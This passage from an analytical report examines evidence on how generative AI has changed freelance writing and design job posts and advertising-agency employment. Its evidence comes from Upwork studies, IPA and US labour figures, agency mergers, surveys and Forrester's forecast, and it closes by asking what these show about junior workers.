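Among writing jobs, posts for "About us" pages fell by 59% relative to the unaffected groups, property descriptions by 52% and blog content by 20%. Posts for fiction, editing and explainer-video scripts did not fall significantly. The losses were concentrated in projects expected to last three weeks or less. Posts for building AI chatbots almost tripled, and those for machine learning rose by roughly a quarter. These were new tasks, but few copywriters can build a chatbot, so the gains went mostly to other workers.

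In substitutable work, job posts fell by similar amounts at every level of experience. Beginners fared worse than experienced freelancers in complementary work, such as programming, where posts for novices fell by about 15%. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies may have given AI to their own junior staff and needed fewer novice freelancers. This fits what employed designers and agency managers feared for juniors better than the fear that AI replaces only basic tasks.

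### Conflicting evidence on images

The early records are much less clear for graphic designers than for writers. Hui and colleagues found the same fall in both trades. But Liu and colleagues (2023), who also used Upwork data, found a drop in text and coding work and none in image work, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancing. Liu's team thought the image tools of the time were too limited.

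The summary figures in the working paper by Demirci and colleagues also raise a doubt about the 17% fall. Design and 3D modelling made up 27.6% of posts before the image generators and 30.2% afterwards, while manual work went from 12.2% to 13.5%. Relative to manual work, the total number of image posts fell by only about 1%. The same rough calculation for writing gives a 29% fall, close to the published 30%. The published estimates average across 61 countries, so a country with a handful of posts a week counts as much as the United States. The fall in image work may have happened mostly in countries where clients post few jobs.

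Teutloff and colleagues put most graphic design in their unaffected group because the first version of ChatGPT couldn't generate images. Their results hardly changed when they excluded graphic design. They also cite Lysyakov and Viswanathan's (2023) study of a crowdsourcing platform, where less capable designers left after image-generating AI arrived and more capable ones moved to more complex tasks. If that happened widely, the number of design job posts could stay level while some designers lost their livelihoods.

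### Platform records up to 2026

The newest records are in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. It gives each category's share of all Upwork posts in the first half of 2026 and the change from a year earlier.

| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
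| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |

Three years after ChatGPT's release, writing was still losing share, while graphic design's share was nearly stable despite much better image models. Video's share grew even as video generators improved, perhaps because clients wanted more video once it became cheaper. The report doesn't give the total behind these shares, but Upwork posts overall fell between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, and content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast. A category could therefore gain share and still offer fewer jobs.

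Chin and colleagues also compare these posts with what people use ChatGPT for. Content writing accounts for 14.5% of the conversations they sampled, and video and animation for about 1%. Of 63 categories, 43 follow the expected pattern, in which work that people often do in ChatGPT loses share on Upwork and other work gains it. The other 20 don't, so other factors are also changing demand. The report is descriptive and has no comparison group. Upwork, which earns money from freelancers' work, and OpenAI, which sells the software, both benefit from its message that freelancers still have a role.

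### Prices and pay

The adoption bind depends on the claim by Hasan's interviewees that AI had lowered the price of small jobs. Platform evidence on prices is thinner than the evidence on job posts. Demirci and colleagues found that the automation-prone jobs still on offer were more complex and paid more, which seems to contradict the interviewees. But the average price can rise even when no individual job pays better. Suppose clients post ten simple jobs at $20 and ten difficult ones at $100, an average of $60. If eight of the simple jobs disappear and the price of the difficult ones drops to $90, the average rises to about $78, while total spending falls from $1,200 to $940.

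Teutloff and colleagues report no significant change in clients' budgets for substitutable work. However, they estimate a fall of about 12%, with a 95% range from a 23% fall to a 1% rise, so the result is weak evidence of a fall rather than evidence of steady budgets. The study also found about 22% more applicants per post, which gives clients a reason to offer less when negotiating. Posted budgets wouldn't show those lower offers, so the price tracking Hasan proposes would have to use what clients finally paid.

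Freelancers who learn AI skills may get bigger jobs without earning much more per hour. In the Upwork data, fixed budgets for AI-related posts were 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month, but the hourly rates offered were only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The extra work helps those with spare hours, but it is not the increase in the value of labour that optimists mean by "augmentation".

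### Comparing the records with the interviews

The interviews and the records agree most closely about copywriting. Freelance copywriting posts fell sharply, and in the interviews copywriters reported losing clients, designers worried about content designers, and a startup did without a UX writer. The largest falls were in posts for short, generic texts, which helps explain why one software copywriter kept full-sized projects at current rates.

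Some freelancers seem to have misjudged which work was safe. One web developer in Hasan's study thought web work was still in high demand, but in the year to the first half of 2026 web development lost nearly two percentage points of its share of Upwork posts, more than any other category. Another freelancer had left graphic design for academic writing, mainly because AI could do basic design tasks in two minutes. Design has since held its share of posts much better than content writing, though academic writing may have a different market.

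Employed designers said in interviews that AI sped up parts of their work, and the output measured in the experiments supports this. The experiments can't show whether the designers are right to be confident about their jobs, because the researchers fixed the task and the payment in advance.

The platform records can't show whether those jobs are safe either. Few employed designers find their work on these platforms, and many of the illustrators and photographers who reported losses in the British surveys don't either. When a magazine commissions an illustrator by email or an agency books a photographer directly, Upwork has no record of it. A fall in platform posts may even reflect a company giving the work to its own staff, who now do it with AI. The data would then show the freelancer's loss but not the employee's extra work.

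## Agency headcounts, hiring and industry surveys

Governments and trade bodies count the salaried jobs missing from freelance platform data, and some record workers' ages. Their counts cover far more people than any set of interviews, but they don't show why someone left or why a post stayed vacant.

### Jobs in the United States

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, American advertising, public relations and related firms had 502,100 jobs, the most since November 2000, according to EMARKETER's *US advertising sector’s 3,000 new jobs in September mark its best performance*. EMARKETER is a market research company that follows the monthly figures of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). By August 2026 the industry had 476,000 jobs, about 5% fewer than in September 2023 and 6,900 fewer than a year earlier (EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026)). By contrast,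 BLS (2026) estimates that total US employment rose by 0.6% in the year to October 2026.

The 5% is approximate. Each year BLS adjusts its survey estimates to match unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of the jobs it surveys. Monthly changes are even less certain. In 2023 the bureau cut its estimate of one month's gain in advertising jobs from 2,900 to 1,400.

Advertising agencies make up less than half of this industry, and their headcount barely changed for a long time. Forrester's *A Booming Advertising Talent Market Illustrates The Belated Agency Transformation* put it at nearly 220,000 jobs in May 2022, a record at the time, and EMARKETER's *Ad employment falls again* put it at 218,900 in May 2025.

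Payroll counts leave out the self-employed, but BLS also publishes an index of hours worked in advertising that includes many of them. FRED's *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026) gives 103.0 for 2023, 104.4 for 2024 and 96.7 for 2025, where 2017 is 100. Hours fell by 7.4% in 2025, after hardly changing in the previous two years, when generative AI was already available. The delay fits the idea that employers need time to turn saved hours into smaller teams, but mergers in 2025 could also explain the timing.

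Young workers' share of the industry fell earlier. Adweek calculated from BLS data that people aged 20 to 24 made up 10.5% of the workforce in 2019 and 6.5% in 2024 (EMARKETER's *Advertising industry internships continue to fall amid AI and uncertainty*). In an industry of 480,000 people, four percentage points is about 19,000 workers. But the 2024 share was the lowest since 2020, so the share was at least as low in the first year of the pandemic, before ChatGPT could have replaced junior workers.

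Figures that start in 2022 are more relevant to AI. The data company Live Data Technologies found that staff-level advertising jobs had fallen by 11% since then, while the number of managers and executives had stayed about the same. Agencies and marketing firms had 125% more interns in June 2022 than in January of that year, but in 2025 the summer increase was 40%.

### The British agency census

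The IPA counts its member agencies' staff every September. IPA (2026) reports the sharpest fall in creative agencies.

| IPA member agencies | September 2024 | September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 26,787 | 24,963 | −6.8% |
| Creative and other non-media agencies | 14,775 | 12,659 | −14.3% |
| Media agencies, which plan and buy advertising space | 12,012 | 12,304 | +2.4% |
| Staff aged 25 and under | 3,632 | 2,936 | −19.2% |
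| Staff over 25 (by subtraction) | 23,155 | 22,027 | −4.9% |
| Vacancies | 1,149 | 680 | −40.8% |

Total employment had risen slightly between 2023 and 2024, from 26,630 (Ethical Marketing News' *IPA publishes Agency Census 2024*). The 2025 total is also close to the 24,866 people IPA agencies employed in 2019 (Ethical Marketing News' *IPA Agency Census 2025 shows workforce declines while diversity improves*). However, the workforce has become older, with the share of staff aged 25 and under falling from 17.4% to 11.8% in three years (The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out*). The same article lists only three other large annual contractions since the 1980s, after the early-1990s recession, the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19.

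The number of young staff could have fallen by 19.2% without any dismissals. Suppose the 3,632 young workers were spread evenly over the ages 22 to 25. About a quarter of them, some 900 people, would turn 26 during the year and move into the older group without changing jobs. If agencies had hired only enough young people to replace those who left, the young group would have shrunk by 25%. The actual fall was smaller, so agencies would have hired more young people than left, but too few to also replace those who turned 26. The older group would have gained the same 900 people, yet it shrank by 1,128, so on this assumption about 2,000 more people over 25 left than joined.

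At agencies that gave details, 58.5% of departures were resignations and 14.3% were redundancies. The census also puts staff turnover at 24.8%, or 24.2% without redundancies, which would make redundancies a much smaller share of departures. On either measure, agencies shrank mainly because they didn't refill posts. The share of agencies with trainees or apprentices fell from 56% in 2024 to 43.4% in 2025.

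Only 8% of agencies said they had cut staff in the previous 12 months as a direct result of AI. If those agencies employed 8% of all staff and each cut a tenth of its jobs, AI would account for 0.8 percentage points of the 6.8% fall, or about an eighth. The true share could be much larger if the 8% included the biggest groups. Managers also may not count a post they never advertised as a cut. Another 24% expected AI to reduce their workforce in the following year. The figure was 30% among creative agencies and 10% among media agencies.

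The IPA represents the agencies it counts, so it has little reason to exaggerate their decline, though it also uses the census to argue for more apprenticeships. Its figures cover only member agencies, so they leave out freelancers and the in-house design teams whose members told researchers how AI had changed their tasks.

### Mergers, lost clients and other causes

The largest agency groups were cutting jobs for reasons that would have applied without AI. WPP shed 7,000 jobs between June 2024 and June 2025 as its growth weakened. Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic in December 2025, announced 4,000 job cuts and closed or absorbed well-known agencies. The Media Leader reports that Omnicom merged DDB and MullenLowe into its TBWA agency, and FCB into its BBDO agency. A merged group needs only one finance department and can often serve two clients with one management team.

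EMARKETER later reported that Omnicom and Interpublic had cut more than 8,000 jobs before the merger and expected to lose another 15,000 by mid-2028. These totals are worldwide and may overlap with the 4,000, but they are large compared with the 6,900 jobs the whole American industry lost in a year. WPP planned to cut hundreds more jobs in 2026 as it reorganised around data and AI, so one restructuring can have both causes.

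Companies have an interest in how they explain staffing changes. An agency group with a falling share price may prefer to tell investors that it needs fewer people because of AI than to admit that clients are leaving, which The Media Leader calls "AI-washing". An agency that sells human creativity has an incentive to play down AI's role when it talks to clients. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, found that the five big groups use AI in the same parts of the business but that their 2026 results are moving in different directions. This is one writer's comparison, and it covers business results rather than staff numbers, but it suggests that using AI does not by itself determine how well a group performs.

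Large clients also change agencies. Forrester's *Power, Precision, And Production Create A New Media Agency Landscape* lists Amazon, Coca-Cola, Johnson & Johnson and Mars as examples. When a client moves, one agency loses the work and another gains it, so total employment falls only if the new agency needs fewer people for the same account.

A client may instead give the work to its own staff. If this explained the loss of junior agency jobs, junior marketing jobs at client companies should have grown. According to *How to bolster marketing talent in the age of AI*, by the American agency trade body the 4As, those jobs fell by 8.6% between 2024 and 2025. The 4As has an interest in discouraging clients from doing without agencies, but this fall does not obviously support using them. Clients could still have taken work in-house and given it to experienced employees using AI.

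| Possible main cause | What it would lead us to expect | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Heavy cuts in merged groups and few at independent agencies | Heavy cuts at Omnicom; the IPA's summary doesn't separate the two kinds of agency |
| Clients changing agencies | Losses at some agencies and similar gains at others | A net loss across IPA members |
| Spending moving to the big platforms | Fewer jobs making ads, even at agencies that don't use AI | Creative agencies down 14.3%, media agencies up 2.4% |
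| Work taken in-house | More junior marketing jobs at client companies | An 8.6% fall in the United States |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Fewer juniors in writing and design, whether or not the agency merged | Young staff down 19.2%, but no published split by department |

Agencies can lose work to AI and to the shift toward platforms at the same time. For example, an advertiser might move its budget to Meta because Meta's software now writes and illustrates the ads. The agency's staff would then lose work to software the agency never bought, and its managers could truthfully say that their own use of AI had eliminated no jobs.

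### How to test whether AI is the cause

To test for AI's effect, economists at Stanford University sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and tracked employment at each age. Fortune (2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group fell relative to the least exposed group, and that the difference was large and statistically significant. The estimates for older workers were much smaller. The gap appeared only after late 2022 and was not limited to computing jobs, and the economists ruled out pandemic disruption and interest rates as explanations. They found the effect in employment rather than wages.

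*Frozen job ladder*, by the Canadian bank RBC, used a similar division. It found that the number of workers aged 22 to 27 in the most exposed American occupations had held steady since October 2022, but the share of that age group working in them had fallen by 5%. RBC concluded that firms were hiring more experienced people while keeping the number of beginners flat. Both studies found that young people's prospects in exposed jobs got worse, but RBC's data don't show mass dismissals of juniors. Both cover the whole economy, so neither establishes the cause in advertising.

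The same method would work inside agencies. Suppose a group of agencies has the following staff, with each department starting from 100:

| Department | Juniors, 2022 | Juniors, 2026 | Seniors, 2022 | Seniors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and design | 100 | 70 | 100 | 90 |
| Account management and events | 100 | 85 | 100 | 95 |

Language models and image generators can do more of the work in the writing and design department. Its juniors have fallen by 30%, but some of this would have happened anyway. A general hiring freeze would reduce juniors in both departments, and a lost client who bought mostly creative work would reduce writers and designers of all ages. Dividing each department's juniors by its seniors, and then one department by the other, removes both influences:

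1 − (70/90) ÷ (85/95) = 1 − 0.778 ÷ 0.895 = 13%

So exposure to AI would account for a fall of about 13% in junior writing and design jobs, less than half of the raw decline. That figure would still include the effect of anything else that affected only junior writers and designers after 2022, such as a decision to send banner work to a cheaper country. If seniors gained jobs because AI let them do the juniors' work, the 13% would also combine the seniors' gain with the juniors' loss.

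A researcher could remove the effect of mergers by using only independent agencies. Comparing agencies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would also help, because if AI is replacing juniors, their numbers should have started to fall sooner at the early adopters. The IPA already has members' ages and agency types, but it would need to publish them by department and ask when each agency began using AI.

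### What managers and staff report

Without such a test, the evidence on causes usually comes from managers. In June 2026 the 4As and the consultancy DBC published *Redefining Entry-Level Agency Positions in the Age of AI*, a paper by DBC's president, Bill Daddi, who drew on the views of agency chief executives, founders and heads of staff. According to the introduction, "AI may not be eliminating agency jobs yet", but it is changing whom agencies hire and how careers develop. In the same paper, Sylvia Banderas Coffinet, who heads talent at the 4As, lists hybrid work, consolidation and economic pressure alongside AI.

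MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* also quotes Justin Thomas-Copeland, the chief executive of the 4As, who said that AI had "hyper-accelerated" an existing squeeze on entry-level jobs, and a former head of the agency DDB, who said that the industry had "quietly killed the apprenticeship model". Daddi warns that agencies may run short of middle managers over the next decade. The paper recommends the 4As' onboarding and mentoring programmes to agencies.

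SmartBrief's *Redefining junior level agency positions in the Age of AI* reports that staff-level jobs have fallen 10% since 2022 and that the share of workers aged 20 to 24 has dropped from just over 10% to just over 6%. These figures closely match those from Live Data Technologies and Adweek, and add little independent confirmation. The paper also describes overall agency employment as fairly flat, but if staff-level jobs fell by 10% and the number of managers stayed the same, total employment must have fallen too. The flat total and the 10% fall probably come from different counts.

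At a Digiday event in September 2026, the owner of a small-to-medium agency, speaking anonymously, said that the agency had not hired graduates for some time and probably wouldn't in future (Digiday, *‘Not hiring’ entry-level talent*, 2026). In a survey by Sunup, 57% of senior American agency leaders said that they had slowed or paused entry-level hiring (4As, *Does advertising still believe in its own future*). "Slowed" could mean hiring one fewer trainee, so the survey doesn't measure how many posts disappeared.

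Some agencies are still hiring beginners. PMG filled 190 jobs in 2025, 80 of them with people early in their careers, and focused its hiring on software development, engineering and AI automation (Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’*). The agency Salt XC hired 100 people within two months, most of them beginners, according to 4As' *How agencies are reshaping junior level roles and training*. In Australia, entry-level posts made up 1% of vacancies at 54 digital advertising and advertising technology organisations, but a talent chief at Publicis responded that her group had tripled its hiring of coordinators in a year (AdNews' *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring*, 2026). Agencies that are hiring have a reason to publicise it, so these examples show that beginners can still find jobs, but not that the industry as a whole is recruiting more of them.

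In the Advertising Association's analysis of 14,241 British advertising workers, 63% were enthusiastic about using AI more, 44% said it had already made them more effective, and 10% thought it would fully take over their job function. Juniors, who used AI least, were the most likely to fear this, compared with 2% of top executives. The two most worried groups were creative, design and studio staff, and people who work on automated ad buying.

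The question was about AI taking over a job function completely. An art director who expects AI to halve the number of art directors could disagree with it, so the 10% understates the number who expect job losses. The respondents also still had jobs and had chosen to answer. The Advertising Association represents the whole industry and wants to attract recruits, which may help explain its conclusion that the outlook is broadly positive.

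In a survey by D&AD, a British organisation that runs awards and training for designers and advertising creatives, 43% of people at the start of their careers said that the role they had trained for only partly exists in the form they expected (More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare* (2026)). This figure describes the content of jobs rather than their number, and D&AD has an interest in a message about preparation because it trains young creatives. Its earlier report on AI and creativity found that the industry was cutting things that AI can't replace (Foley (2026), in *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*).

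### New job titles

Optimists argue that AI also creates agency jobs, which is the reinstatement effect in the task model. IPA's *The new job titles AI is generating for adland* collects examples from agency executives but gives no headcounts for them.

Havas Market has appointed an "AI Product & Partnerships Director", who decides which AI systems to build or buy for clients. Its search specialists now try to get brands recommended by chatbots as well as by search engines. Other roles have only been proposed or predicted, such as an "Emotional Strategist" who would keep AI-made sports content from becoming bland, and the "AI Quality Leads" whom Havas expects to need for checking output. A marketing director at the agency UnboundIA described hiring a data scientist who understands how language models work. She also said she would not hire an "agent manager", because every manager should learn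 to supervise AI agents.

Many of these titles include "director", "architect" or "lead", so 22-year-olds are unlikely to get many of the jobs. Brandon Kaplan of McCann New York suggested that the job of redesigning departments around AI may be temporary, and that the larger change is in existing job descriptions. A strategist who used to spend days on desk research now does it in hours and spends more time on ideas. This augments the strategist's work but doesn't add staff.

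The IPA article also quotes the World Economic Forum's forecast that AI will displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million. The forecast covers every kind of work, so advertising could lose jobs even with a net gain of 78 million overall. Jules Love, an AI coach for agencies, argues that digital cameras and Photoshop led to more photographers and designers, and that AI will do the same. Cheaper tools can expand a trade, as Love says, but digital cameras still needed photographers, and agencies that use generated pictures often don't. PMG's hiring is a better guide to where the new jobs are, and many of them are for engineers.

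### Forrester's forecast

The most widely quoted prediction for agency jobs comes from Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies. Its report *Advertising Agencies In The US Will Automate 7.5% Of Jobs By 2030* forecast that automation would eliminate 32,000 jobs, which implies a workforce of about 427,000 (32,000 ÷ 0.075). People who repeat the number often leave out that Forrester expected generative AI to cause less than a third of those losses, about 10,000 jobs or 2.5% of the workforce, and other kinds of automation to cause the rest.

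Forrester expected clerical jobs to make up 28% of the losses to generative AI, sales jobs 22% and market research jobs 18%. It thought that originality protects a job and that creative roles would make up a growing share of agency jobs. It also expected agencies to replace low-paid juniors working under senior managers with well-paid creative people using AI assistants.

The forecast has barely changed, although the tools are now far better than those available when Forrester made it. A later Forrester post put the loss at 33,000 jobs, and the 4As still quoted 7.5% in 2026. By July 2026, Forrester and the 4As were more concerned with how agencies were using the software. They found that agencies and clients focused on saving costs at the expense of growth, and called this "shocking" (MediaPost's *4As, Forrester* (2026)). If agencies keep the savings as profit, the productivity effect that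 would support jobs stays small.

Job figures don't yet show whether Forrester's 7.5% forecast is right. The American industry has lost about 5% of its jobs since September 2023 from all causes, whereas Forrester counted only jobs lost to automation and defined the workforce differently. In Britain, creative agencies lost 14.3% of their staff in a single year. This is evidence against the belief that creative businesses would be the safest, but the IPA's total for those agencies includes accountants and project managers, and Forrester predicted losses in some of those jobs.

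### Were the interviewees right about juniors?

Designers and agency managers told interviewers that beginners would find fewer jobs and get less practice. They were right about the jobs, as young people's share of advertising staff has fallen in both Britain and the United States. British agencies also have fewer vacancies and trainees, and American agencies have fewer staff-level jobs. The loss of practice is harder to measure, and the evidence for it still comes mostly from senior people's accounts.

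They were also right that AI would be involved, since some agencies say they cut staff because of it and the Stanford pattern is what one would expect if AI had an effect. But mergers and weak demand were reducing jobs at the same time, and no published agency figures separate these causes well enough to estimate how much of the loss was due to AI. The managers also helped make their own forecast come true. A creative director who doesn't advertise for a junior copywriter because they expect AI to replace the role has removed the job, whether or not the software could have done the work.

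The British figures cover jobs up to September 2025, before the image and video models of 2026 and before the year in which almost a quarter of agencies expected AI to reduce their staff. They also count only people who got agency jobs, so the IPA's census leaves out graduates who applied to agencies that year and ended up in other work. Most interview studies would leave them out too.
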